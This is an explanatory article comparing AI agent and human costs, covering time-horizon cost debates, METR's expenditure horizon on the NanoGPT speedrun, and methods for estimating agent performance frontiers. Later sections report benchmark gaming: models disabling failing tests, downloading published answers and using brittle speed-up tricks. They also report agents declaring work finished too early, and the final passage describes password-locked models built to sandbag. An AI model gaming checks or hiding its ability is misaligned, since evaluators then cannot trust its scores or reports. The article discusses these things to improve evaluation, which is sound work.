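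That last observation weakens Ord's original argument. Suppose an old model levels off at one-hour tasks, which it does for $2 each. A new model does those tasks for $1 each and levels off at eight-hour tasks, which cost $40 each. The hourly cost at the plateau has risen from $2 to $5, but the new model is cheaper on everything the old one could do, and it can do eight-hour tasks that no agent could do before.

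Redwood later replaced the invented curves with measurements, and found no sign that progress depended on paying a growing share of human cost:

- The ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's 50% time horizon hadn't risen.
- Among the tasks that agents solved, longer ones didn't have higher ratios.
- Capping spending at a fixed fraction of human cost barely slowed the growth of time horizons. Even with a cap of 1/32, the horizon doubled about every three months.

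The most direct test is to cap spending on each task at a fixed share of the cost of human work. If a human costs $120 per hour, a cap of 1/32 allows $3.75 for each hour of human work, or $30 for an eight-hour task. The cap may shorten every model's horizon, but if progress came mainly from spending a larger share of human cost, horizons under the cap would have grown much more slowly.

Redwood's results are hard to reconcile with Ord's figures. Ord estimates that o3 always costs at least $40 per hour, which would leave it with no measurable horizon under a cap of $3.75.

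### Budgets, bills and failed runs

Part of the gap can come from what each method counts as the cost of a task. Ord's method relies on curves that METR produces by stopping runs at successive points. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explains that at each point it counts every unfinished run as a failure. The horizontal axis therefore shows the most a run could have spent, and many runs finish for less.

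Suppose a person would charge $240 for a two-hour task, and an agent may spend up to that much on it. Half of the agent's runs succeed, at an average cost of $40, and the other half fail after reaching the $240 limit.

| What counts as the agent's cost | Amount | Ratio to human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average successful run | $40 | 0.17 |
| Average run | $140 | 0.58 |
| Budget | $240 | 1.00 |
| Cost per success with retries | $280 | 1.17 |

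The same runs can make the agent look six times cheaper than a person or slightly more expensive, depending on how the costs are compared. Dividing the budget by the horizon, as Ord does, gives a ratio of agent cost to human cost of 1. Counting only solved tasks, as one of Redwood's comparisons does, gives 0.17. The last row is the relevant one for a buyer who can retry until the agent succeeds.

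Failed runs can account for most of the spending. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, reports that 83% to 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra averaged $101 per solved task and $664 per unsolved one. The unsolved tasks were presumably harder, so the gap can't be attributed to failure alone, but a comparison restricted to solved tasks would omit most of the spending.

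### Flaws that favour Ord's conclusion

The prices are the weakest part of Ord's data. If METR's estimates for OpenAI's models were five times too high, o3's rate for 90-minute tasks would be $70 per hour instead of $350, and GPT-5's rate for two-hour tasks would be $24 instead of $120. Both would be cheaper than the engineer. GPT-5 and o3 had some of the longest horizons in the chart, so lower prices for them would weaken the link between long horizons and high hourly costs.

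Some independent evidence suggests the estimates were too high. In September 2025, METR's David Rein told the AXRP podcast that, on the longer tasks, a run using the usual limit of about 8 million tokens cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert. Rein didn't have exact figures, but a tenth of $120 per hour is $12, far below what Ord read off the chart for o3 and GPT-5.

Ord found the same link between horizon and cost in a METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars. Counting tokens avoids the price problem, but METR warns that comparing token use between models on this chart can be misleading because their interfaces and scaffolds differ. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model, METR had to use an interface that couldn't return several candidate actions from one request. The scaffold therefore used more tokens for each action, for a reason unrelated to the model's ability.

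Letting runs continue after they stop being useful can also create a false upward trend in costs. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used up to then, although gains beyond 5 million were modest. Dividing the full budget by the horizon could overstate the necessary spending about sixfold, and giving newer models larger budgets would then make costs appear to rise. Ord avoids most of this error by using whole curves.

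Late submissions are still a problem. METR reminds agents to submit when they are close to running out of tokens, and some models' scores jump at that point. An agent may have had a working solution much earlier, but its success appears on the curve only near the full budget. This makes long horizons look more expensive than they are. Useless extra steps also raise Redwood's ratios, so if newer models wasted more on them, the true ratio may even have fallen.

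Greenblatt's main objection to the curves was that stopping an agent early doesn't show what it could have done with a small budget, because METR tells its agents their token limit and they may pace themselves accordingly. Scaffolds such as METR's Triframe, which weigh several possible actions at each step, also suit an evaluator seeking the best performance more than a buyer trying to save money. Tuning for low cost would probably move many points on the curves to the left. Ord accepted that METR's curves aren't efficient frontiers.

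The same flaw probably makes the horizons measured under Redwood's 1/32 cap too short, if Redwood applied the cap to runs that hadn't been set up for such a small budget. The effect on the doubling time is unclear, because it depends on whether a tight budget handicaps newer models more than older ones.

Switching to a commercial scaffold wouldn't necessarily correct the error. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, but an unsuitable scaffold could make an hour of work look several times more expensive than it needs to be.

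### Flaws that favour Redwood's conclusion

Cut-offs remove expensive successes from the data, which matters most for Redwood's comparison of solved tasks. Suppose every run has a token limit worth $24. If human labor costs $120 per hour, an agent can spend up to 20% of the human cost on a one-hour task but only 2.5% on an eight-hour task. If most eight-hour tasks needed 10%, they would go unsolved and drop out of the comparison. The ratio of agent cost to human cost could therefore look flat or falling among solved tasks while the true cost of long tasks was rising.

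The capped trend is less vulnerable to this problem. Successes that cost more than 1/32 of the human price don't count under the cap, so losing them to a token limit doesn't change the trend. A token limit would matter only if it stopped runs before they reached the cap, which would shorten the measured horizons. Of Redwood's three results, the capped trend is the strongest evidence against the claim that progress comes only from higher spending.

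High estimates of human cost also make agents look cheap. On METR's few real programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio holds more widely and both earn the same wage, an agent that costs 1/32 as much as a contractor costs 16% to 56% as much as a maintainer. The agent's cost advantage would therefore be much smaller for a company with experienced staff.

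This affects Ord's ratios as much as Redwood's, and it changes the trend only if contractors are slower by a different factor on long tasks than on short ones. Leaving out failed human attempts biases the human times in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues think this bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Correcting it would raise the human cost of long tasks and lower the agents' ratios there, which would support Redwood's case.

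### Fixed performance gets cheaper while the best gets dearer

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a different objection to Ord. Ord's analysis covered only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it couldn't show how quickly the same abilities became cheaper afterwards. Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that users pay for these every time. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year.

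On FrontierMath, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for that score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold per year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell for models on the efficient frontier, and how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for price. They calculated the price of each benchmark run by multiplying the tokens used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, across three benchmarks. Because they priced whole runs, their figures include the cost of reasoning models' longer outputs.

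| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score (90% interval) | Yearly growth in odds of success | Same, at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 13.5-fold | 9.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | 3.0-fold | 2.4-fold |

The last two columns convert the study's coefficients into odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the logarithmic scale of the regression, higher spending accounts for about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but about 15% on the mathematics problems and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. Improvement at a fixed price was therefore substantial on the first two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three that tests agents, but its estimates come from 13 data points,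 and the interval for its price trend includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

These figures are also correlations, and they depend on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that had set records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for price made no difference to the rate of progress, but seven models are too few to be conclusive.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The two trends are compatible because a record score can require far more computation than the previous one. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next record takes 100 times as much computation, it costs ten times as much as the last one.

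The benchmark questions stayed the same, so Greenblatt's distinction doesn't explain this rise. A person would have charged no more to answer them in 2025 than in 2024, so the best models' cost rose as a share of human cost. It started from a very low base, however. Among models that had ever been on the efficient frontier for GPQA Diamond, the median price of running the whole benchmark was $0.08. Spending can grow many times over and still be trivial next to an expert's fee, but not indefinitely. If models cost 1/32 as much as a person and that ratio tripled every year, they would reach human cost in a little over three years.

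Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely because they hold different things fixed. Earlier data from Epoch AI, through early 2025, show the price per token for a given level of performance falling 9- to 900-fold per year, and 40-fold per year for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond. These figures don't account for how many tokens a model uses, so they overstate the savings where a cheap reasoning model writes much more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) instead tracks token prices within market tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, but showed almost no steady decline for flagship models. Models within a tier also improve over time, so the price of any fixed ability falls faster than the tier's price.

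The best performance still cost much more in October 2026. Running all of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* cost about $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest success rate, and roughly a sixth of that with the next strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheapest model, Hunyuan hy4, cost about $285.

Falling prices allow a rough estimate of how long an ability stays uneconomic after it first appears. If an agent initially costs k times as much as a person and the price of that ability falls by a factor of f each year, it matches the human price after

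log k / log f years

If Ord's highest figure is right, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as an engineer on 90-minute tasks. If prices fall five- to tenfold per year, another model could match the engineer's price within about six to eight months and reach a tenth of it within about 18 to 25 months. These rates of decline come mostly from question-answering benchmarks, so they may not hold for agents. But if k stays the same across model generations, as Redwood's results suggest, practical use follows the headline trend with a constant delay. The delay grows only if k rises or prices fall more slowly.

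## At what budget does a person become better value than an agent?

Cost ratios are easiest to calculate when a task has a definite end, such as fixing a bug. Much of AI research is more open-ended. An engineer can nearly always make a training program a little faster, so a buyer has to decide how much to spend and whether to spend it on a person or an agent. The better choice can depend on the budget, because agents tend to make quick progress and then stall.

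### The expenditure horizon and the cost saving

In July 2026, METR proposed rating agents by the budget at which a person catches up with them. Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches for x dollars, and s_H(x) the score a person reaches for the same money. As METR defines it formally, the expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Suppose a person charges $2,500 for each 1% speed-up of a program, and an agent's results are as follows.

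| Agent's budget | Speed-up | Price of the same speed-up from a person | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | 1.1% | $2,750 | $1,250 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |
| $5,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | −$2,000 |

At the expenditure horizon of $3,000, the agent and a person would both achieve 1.2%. But a sensible buyer would stop paying the agent much earlier. Increasing the agent's budget by $1,000, from $500 to $1,500, adds another 0.3%, which a person would achieve for $750.

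METR's other measure, the cost saving, takes this into account. It is the highest value, over all budgets, of

s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x

The cost saving is the amount a person would need to match the agent's score, minus what the agent spent. On smooth curves, the saving is largest where one more dollar would improve the person's score and the agent's by the same amount. The largest saving in the table is $1,500. METR considers the cost saving closer to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

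The horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person, so the agent may still do worse at some smaller budgets. For example, an agent that has to spend $200 reading the code before it improves anything does worse than the person at first, but could still have a horizon of $3,000.

### Why twice the money doesn't buy twice the gain

If an agent beats a person at $1,000, a buyer with $2,000 might expect to run it twice and get twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the lowest, which make up a share λ of the total. People find the remaining apples within reach at a rate r_H per dollar, and agents at a rate r_A. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples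 still on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 20% of the apples, and the rates per $1,000 are 2 for the agent and 0.1 for the person.

| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17.3% | 9.5% |
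| $2,000 | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| $3,000 | 20.0% | 25.9% |

Spending a second $1,000 on the agent adds only 2.3 points, because the agent gets most of the points it can from the first $1,000. The person overtakes the agent at a budget of about $2,200.

With $2,000, the best plan is to use both. The buyer should switch from the agent to the person when their marginal returns are equal, which happens once spending on the agent reaches

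(1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

This is about $780 here. Spending the other $1,220 on the person brings the total to 25.5%, well above what either would pick alone.

In this model, the horizon also depends on who has worked on the problem before. Earlier human work removes low and high apples in equal proportion, so it doesn't change whether the person or the agent is better value. Earlier agent work removes only low apples, so if an agent had already spent $1,000 on the tree in this example, the person would be better value from the next dollar onwards, and the same agent would have a horizon of zero in a new test.

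Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how far agents could get in March 2026 are loose. For well-studied optimisation problems, they put the limit at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

### The human price of a 1% speed-up

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 successive records.

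METR first estimated what such improvements cost when people make them. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total. Those records added up to a 9.8% speed-up, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. It estimated 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low by a factor of 1.58. Correcting for that gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 per hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

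The price could easily be wrong. METR's 95% interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, which on its own allows a price of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The estimate also leaves out a lot of thinking that wasn't assigned to a particular record. METR's interview notes say one contributor spent around 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas, though the main text describes this as several days. By comparison, METR estimates that everyone's work on all 82 records took about 1,650 hours.

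The model estimated that an original improvement took about eight times as much work per 1% as one copied from elsewhere. In an earlier survey of the speedrun, METR found that the first 20 records mostly imported or adapted known techniques, while a third of the later ones were original. METR therefore based its price on the later records, where the cost of each 1% had stayed fairly steady.

### Six agents with about $10,000 each

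METR then ran six models for up to five days each, with 32 H100s and a budget of about $10,000 for tokens and computing. The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. The scaffold prompted them to keep going, because agents often declare a project finished too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes the same problem in two research agents, which both stopped with more than half of their token budget left.

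Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster. METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left both with a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 at the top and GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

These improvements are small. At $2,500 per 1%, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a gain of 1.2%, or about one second of training time. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% by its horizon, and the remaining two-thirds of its budget raised that to only about 1.5%.

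The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' changes fit to merge into the project. Both models had also used brittle tricks, such as ending training as soon as the error reached the target. The acceptable changes accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost about $2,250 and $1,250 to get from a person. The human records had all passed the maintainer's review, so these figures are fairer upper limits for the two horizons than METR's headline numbers.

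The starting point may have made the agents look worse. At least one of the earlier records was AI-generated, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. But METR discarded a set of runs that started from an older record, record 12, because the models knew about later records and reused their ideas.

### Would a cheaper scaffold change the result?

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The agents had four machines throughout, and METR thinks they used them wastefully, but argues that a more efficient scaffold wouldn't change the horizons much. Readers can check this against METR's results for other human prices.

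| Human price of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Making an agent four times cheaper has the same effect on the comparison as making the person four times more expensive, except that every dollar amount is a quarter as large. If a better scaffold had cut the agents' costs fourfold, the horizons would therefore have been a quarter of those in the last row, or $3,600 and $2,350. METR's argument holds up well here because both agents had nearly stopped improving, and once an agent's curve is flat, its horizon is its total gain multiplied by the human price.

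Higher costs would have mattered much more. By the same reasoning, a scaffold 2.5 times as expensive would have reduced the horizons to $300 for Opus 4.8 and $400 for GPT-5.5, putting GPT-5.5 ahead instead of Opus 4.8. An evaluator can therefore ignore the scaffold's inefficiency only after checking that the agent reaches its plateau well before the crossing.

The cost saving is also more sensitive than the horizon to the agent's costs, so a cheaper scaffold would make the agent considerably more valuable to a buyer while barely changing its horizon. The first row of the table implies that, beyond $120, Opus 4.8 always gained less than 1% per $1,000. This and its $3,300 horizon limit its cost saving to less than $2,000. If its costs were cut to a quarter, it would reach the same 1.3% for $825 instead of $3,300, a saving of at least $2,475.

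This arithmetic doesn't account for a scaffold that helps an agent find better ideas. If Opus 4.8 had levelled off at 2% instead of 1.5%, its horizon could have been as high as $5,000. METR thinks a higher maximum is unlikely, but it tested only one scaffold in this study. Evidence from a related contest, reported in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, is inconclusive. Kimi K3's best result was 44 training steps better in one scaffold than in another, but two runs with the same model and scaffold typically differed by about as much.

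The human price is still the larger uncertainty. Raising it from $2,500 to $10,000 makes both horizons about four times as long, and lowering it to $1,000 shortens them by a factor of at least 14.

### Other cases where people overtake agents

*RE-Bench* showed the same pattern in 2024, when human experts narrowly overtook the agents at eight hours. By 32 hours the experts were scoring twice as high, according to Stanford HAI's *technical performance*. But those budgets are in hours, and an agent that costs less per hour than an expert gets more hours for the same money. With equal budgets in dollars, the expert would therefore take longer to catch up.

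People still overtook agents in a September 2026 study, *When Agents Slow Down*, which used AtCoder's heuristic contests. In these contests, programmers spend up to two weeks improving solutions to a problem with no known best answer. In one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly but then levelled off within runs of up to three days, while the top ten human contestants kept improving and passed them. This is a demanding comparison, since few employers could hire people that good. Picking contestants by their final rank also favours those who improved late, so an average programmer would probably improve more slowly.

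METR's study didn't include the strongest models available when it came out. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among those missing. Prime Intellect tested all three in August, on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of steps by 17%. That is far more than the 1.5% gain in METR's study, but Prime Intellect's agents started from a much less optimised program. Nobody has estimated what the human improvements on this version cost, so the result doesn't give an expenditure horizon.

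None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, which fits the idea that agents can reach only some of the apples. An earlier experiment suggests that people can also bring more apples within agents' reach, which the basic model leaves out. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks and about 14,000 chip-hours on the same version of the contest. They beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps by 60 steps, after around 100 human interventions. When the researchers demanded new ideas, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline. They made further progress by combining and tuning methods from new human records.

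### When agents win at every budget

If an agent does better than a person at every budget, the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR suggests instead choosing a target score and dividing the amount a person would need to spend to reach it by the amount the agent would need. If a person needs $5,000 for a 2% speed-up and an agent needs $500, the agent costs a tenth as much at that target. The ratio can differ between targets, so an evaluator should report it for several.

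Even before that point, the horizon becomes hard to measure as agents get closer to people. Suppose the person gains 1% per $2,500 and the agent has stopped improving. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the agent's score moves the crossing by $250. If the agent is instead still gaining 1% per $2,750 near the crossing, the two lines are almost parallel, and the same error moves it by $2,750.

### People working with agents

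Agents can be useful to researchers even if their expenditure horizon is low. METR measured agents working alone, whereas researchers usually direct them, check their results and choose which ideas to pursue. People who use agents only where they help should do at least as well, at every budget, as people or agents working alone. METR notes that this doesn't always happen, citing an earlier experiment in which people did worse with AI help. It would like to compare researchers with and without agents on the same problem, but such an experiment is hard to organise.

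OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents highly as assistants. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median researcher's agent use costs $2,400 a day at list prices, twice the cost of an eight-hour day at METR's wage of $150 per hour. These figures reflect what people would give up or spend, and don't measure how much more research they complete. The agents also need supervision. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. A full comparison would include the cost of that time, whereas METR's horizons count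 only tokens and computing.

METR later found a much larger effect inside a company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, recounts METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI's help with research. This is compatible with horizons of a few thousand dollars on NanoGPT, because Anthropic's researchers work alongside newer models on many problems, while the NanoGPT agents worked alone on a single problem that people had already been optimising for two years.

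## How can the true frontier be estimated from limited tests?

Comparisons between agents and people depend on the agents' performance curves, which evaluators measure with a few configurations, a limited set of tasks and limited money. The true frontier, the best performance any setup could achieve at each budget, may be well above the curves they measure. Evaluators can estimate a lower bound on it, as long as their method doesn't inflate the scores.

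### A procedure with a worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 250 tasks and wants to know the best one model can do for $1, $3 and $10 per task.

1. Split the tasks at random into 50 for development, 100 for comparing configurations and 100 for the final score. Tasks that resemble one another, such as several bugs from the same project, should stay in one group.
2. Choose configurations that differ in ways likely to matter, for example a bare command-line scaffold, a commercial scaffold and one in which a second copy of the model reviews the work.
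3. Tune each configuration on the development tasks by reading failed runs, fixing faults and adjusting prompts and tools. Keep a record of every version.
4. Freeze the configurations, so that nobody changes a prompt after seeing a disappointing result.
5. Run each one several times on the comparison tasks with the full $10, and record when each success comes.
6. Read the $1 and $3 scores off the same runs by counting only the successes that came in time.
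7. Take the highest score at each budget. These points form the upper envelope.
8. Run the winner for each budget on the 100 final tasks, and report those scores with their uncertainty.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Budget per task | Bare | Commercial | With reviewer | Winner on the final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 31% | 24% | 12% | 30% |
| $3 | 42% | 45% | 33% | 43% |
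| $10 | 44% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

The upper envelope is 31%, 45% and 55%, but the evaluator reports 30%, 43% and 51%. With five runs per task, the comparison stage costs at most $15,000. The final stage costs at most $7,000, because each winner runs only up to the budget at which it won.

A score of 51% on 100 tasks has a 95% interval of about 41% to 61%. If each task is run five times, treating the runs as 500 independent results would shrink the margin from 10 points to 4, but this may overstate the precision. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the repeat runs add no information and the margin is still 10 points. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, when they calculate the interval. Even a correct interval reflects only chance variation in tasks and runs, and doesn't account for setups nobody tried.

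The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, describes a similar split in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The guide formally excludes agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them too. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With 250 tasks, for example, a final set of 20% would have only 50 tasks and a margin of error of about 14 points. An evaluator with few tasks has to compromise, because a larger final set leaves fewer tasks for tuning, and a small tuning set makes it easy to fit a prompt to the quirks of those tasks.

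### When a long run can't stand in for a short one

Estimating scores at smaller budgets from long runs assumes that an agent spends the first dollar of a $10 run as it would spend its only dollar. METR's general condition is that the agent's actions must depend only on what has happened so far, not on what it expects to happen later. An agent that plans for $10 may spend the first dollar reading code instead of trying a quick repair, which would make the $1 score estimated from the long runs too low.

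METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice. The web-search experiment described earlier doesn't settle the question, because it compared agents that knew their limit with agents that didn't, rather than agents that expected different budgets.

The final stage of the procedure can avoid the problem, because each winner runs with its real limit and the evaluator can state that limit in the prompt. The wording of the budget message should be frozen with the rest of the prompt, and only the amount should change. If the $1 winner does much better on the final tasks than the long runs suggested, the evaluator should also test the other configurations with a real $1 limit, since one of them might have won under that limit.

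The evaluator also needs a way to score unfinished work. This is easy when a test suite can check the agent's code at any point. It was expensive on the NanoGPT speedrun, because METR had to re-run the intermediate versions many times. If there is no way to pick out a correct answer, the fairest way to score the agent at $1 is to use its latest answer when it had spent that much.

The evaluator can also use the long runs to estimate how well an agent would do if the budget were split across several shorter runs, as in McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of one long run with ten short ones. If there is a way to pick out a correct result, the evaluator can add plans such as five $2 runs to the envelope without running more tests, although cutting runs short has the same drawback as before.

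### Picking the best of many results

Suppose ten configurations are equally good and each would solve 50% of tasks in the long run. On 100 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of five percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the expected best score is

50% + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%

None of the ten configurations is that good. The expected best score is about 53% with two configurations and about 63% with 100. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will therefore seem to have found a better prompt even if all the prompts work equally well.

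The calculation assumes that errors are independent, as if each configuration were tested on its own 100 tasks. Evaluators usually give all of them the same tasks, which reduces the bias because an easy set raises every score. Suppose every configuration always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. Luck then affects only about 33 tasks, and the expected best score falls to about 54%. With five runs per task, it falls to 52%.

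Testing all configurations on the same tasks removes only the luck that affects them equally. One scaffold may be better at web tasks and another at mathematics, even if they are equally good overall. If the sample happens to contain many web tasks, the first will score higher no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the runs.

Testing the winner on fresh tasks removes the bias from both sources. In the example, the winner's expected score on new tasks is 50%, because those tasks were not used to choose it. The evaluator has to report that score even if it is disappointing. Testing the runner-up on the same tasks and reporting the better of the two scores would bring the bias back.

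An evaluator with only 100 tasks can split them in half, choose the best configuration on the first half, and score it on the second. The evaluator then repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two scores. Every task contributes to the result, and each score comes from tasks that were not used to choose the configuration being scored.

The bias can differ between budgets, because the evaluator selects the highest-scoring configuration separately at each one. It tends to be largest where many configurations have similar scores. It also affects frontiers drawn from public leaderboards, where readers rarely know how many versions each team tried before submitting one. A score of 58% is much stronger evidence of an agent's performance if it came from the first version tried than if it was the best of ten.

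### Cheating, leaked answers and broken tasks

Some errors don't shrink with more tasks or runs. The Network's guide lists ways models have scored highly without solving the task, such as looking up benchmark answers online, disabling failing tests and finding solution files left in the test environment. Models may also have seen the answers in training. Faulty tasks lower scores instead, as can happen when a scoring program rejects correct answers or a file the agent needs is missing.

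Suppose the agent can cheat on a share c of the tasks and always does, a share b is broken and can't be solved, and the agent solves a share p of the sound tasks. The measured score is

c + (1 − c − b) × p

If p is 50%, c is 6% and b is 10%, the measured score is 48%. The two errors nearly cancel, so the average looks about right.

Cheating and broken tasks affect different parts of the frontier, so their effects don't cancel. Downloading an answer takes very few tokens, so cheating mostly raises scores at small budgets. Broken tasks lower the plateau. If 10% of tasks are broken, even a perfect agent could solve only 90%. Broken tasks also make the agent look expensive, since it may spend its whole budget on an unsolvable task. If sound tasks cost $3 on average and each broken one uses up the full $10, the broken tasks account for 27% of the spending.

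Tuning can make cheating worse by favoring scaffolds that allow it. If one scaffold has web access and its agents download published solutions, as agents did in Liu and Han's first tests, that scaffold will score highest on the development tasks. Testing it on fresh tasks with the same loophole won't reveal that it scored well by cheating.

The Network recommends turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment, and using a language model to search the transcripts for cheating, after checking the model's judgements against people's. Even if an evaluator reads 30 randomly chosen successful runs by hand and finds no cheating, up to about 10% of the successes could still have come from cheating.

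It's fairest to remove a faulty task for every configuration, and to decide whether to remove it without looking at which configuration would benefit. High scores alone don't justify removing a task. In its guidelines for eliciting capabilities, METR (2024) asks for specific evidence that a model has memorised the answer, such as long verbatim quotations or a high score despite poor reasoning.

### Deciding which failures to fix

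METR's guidelines also cover what evaluators should do when an agent fails. They distinguish failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, the scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the agent may refuse a request or submit unchecked work with most of its budget left. Evaluators should fix these even if they first appear in the final test.
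- **Real limitations** have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome them on the development tasks and then accept any that remain in the final test.
- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on long tasks, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators can either fix these in the final test or treat them as real limitations after working on them in development.

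METR worried mainly about underestimating models, and its rules tend to overestimate them instead. When a spurious failure appears in the final test, evaluators may fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator blames ten of the failures on a bug and reruns them. If each rerun has an even chance of success, the score rises to 55% on average, even if the bug didn't cause any of the failures. It would be fairer to rerun every task the bug could have affected, including the ones the agent solved.

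The guidelines list several warning signs. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the final ones suggests that the evaluators have overfitted the setup. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and occasional successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that something keeps crashing. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

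AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) focuses more on experimental design. Under the protocol, researchers start from a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, decide what kind of analysis they will do and keep test data out of tuning. They also report failed attempts, so that colleagues don't repeat them and readers can use the number of attempts to judge how much of the best score might be luck.

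### Testing elicitation on models with a known ability

Evaluators normally can't check how much of a model's ability they have missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made this measurable by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can measure how much of that ability an elicitation method recovers without the password.

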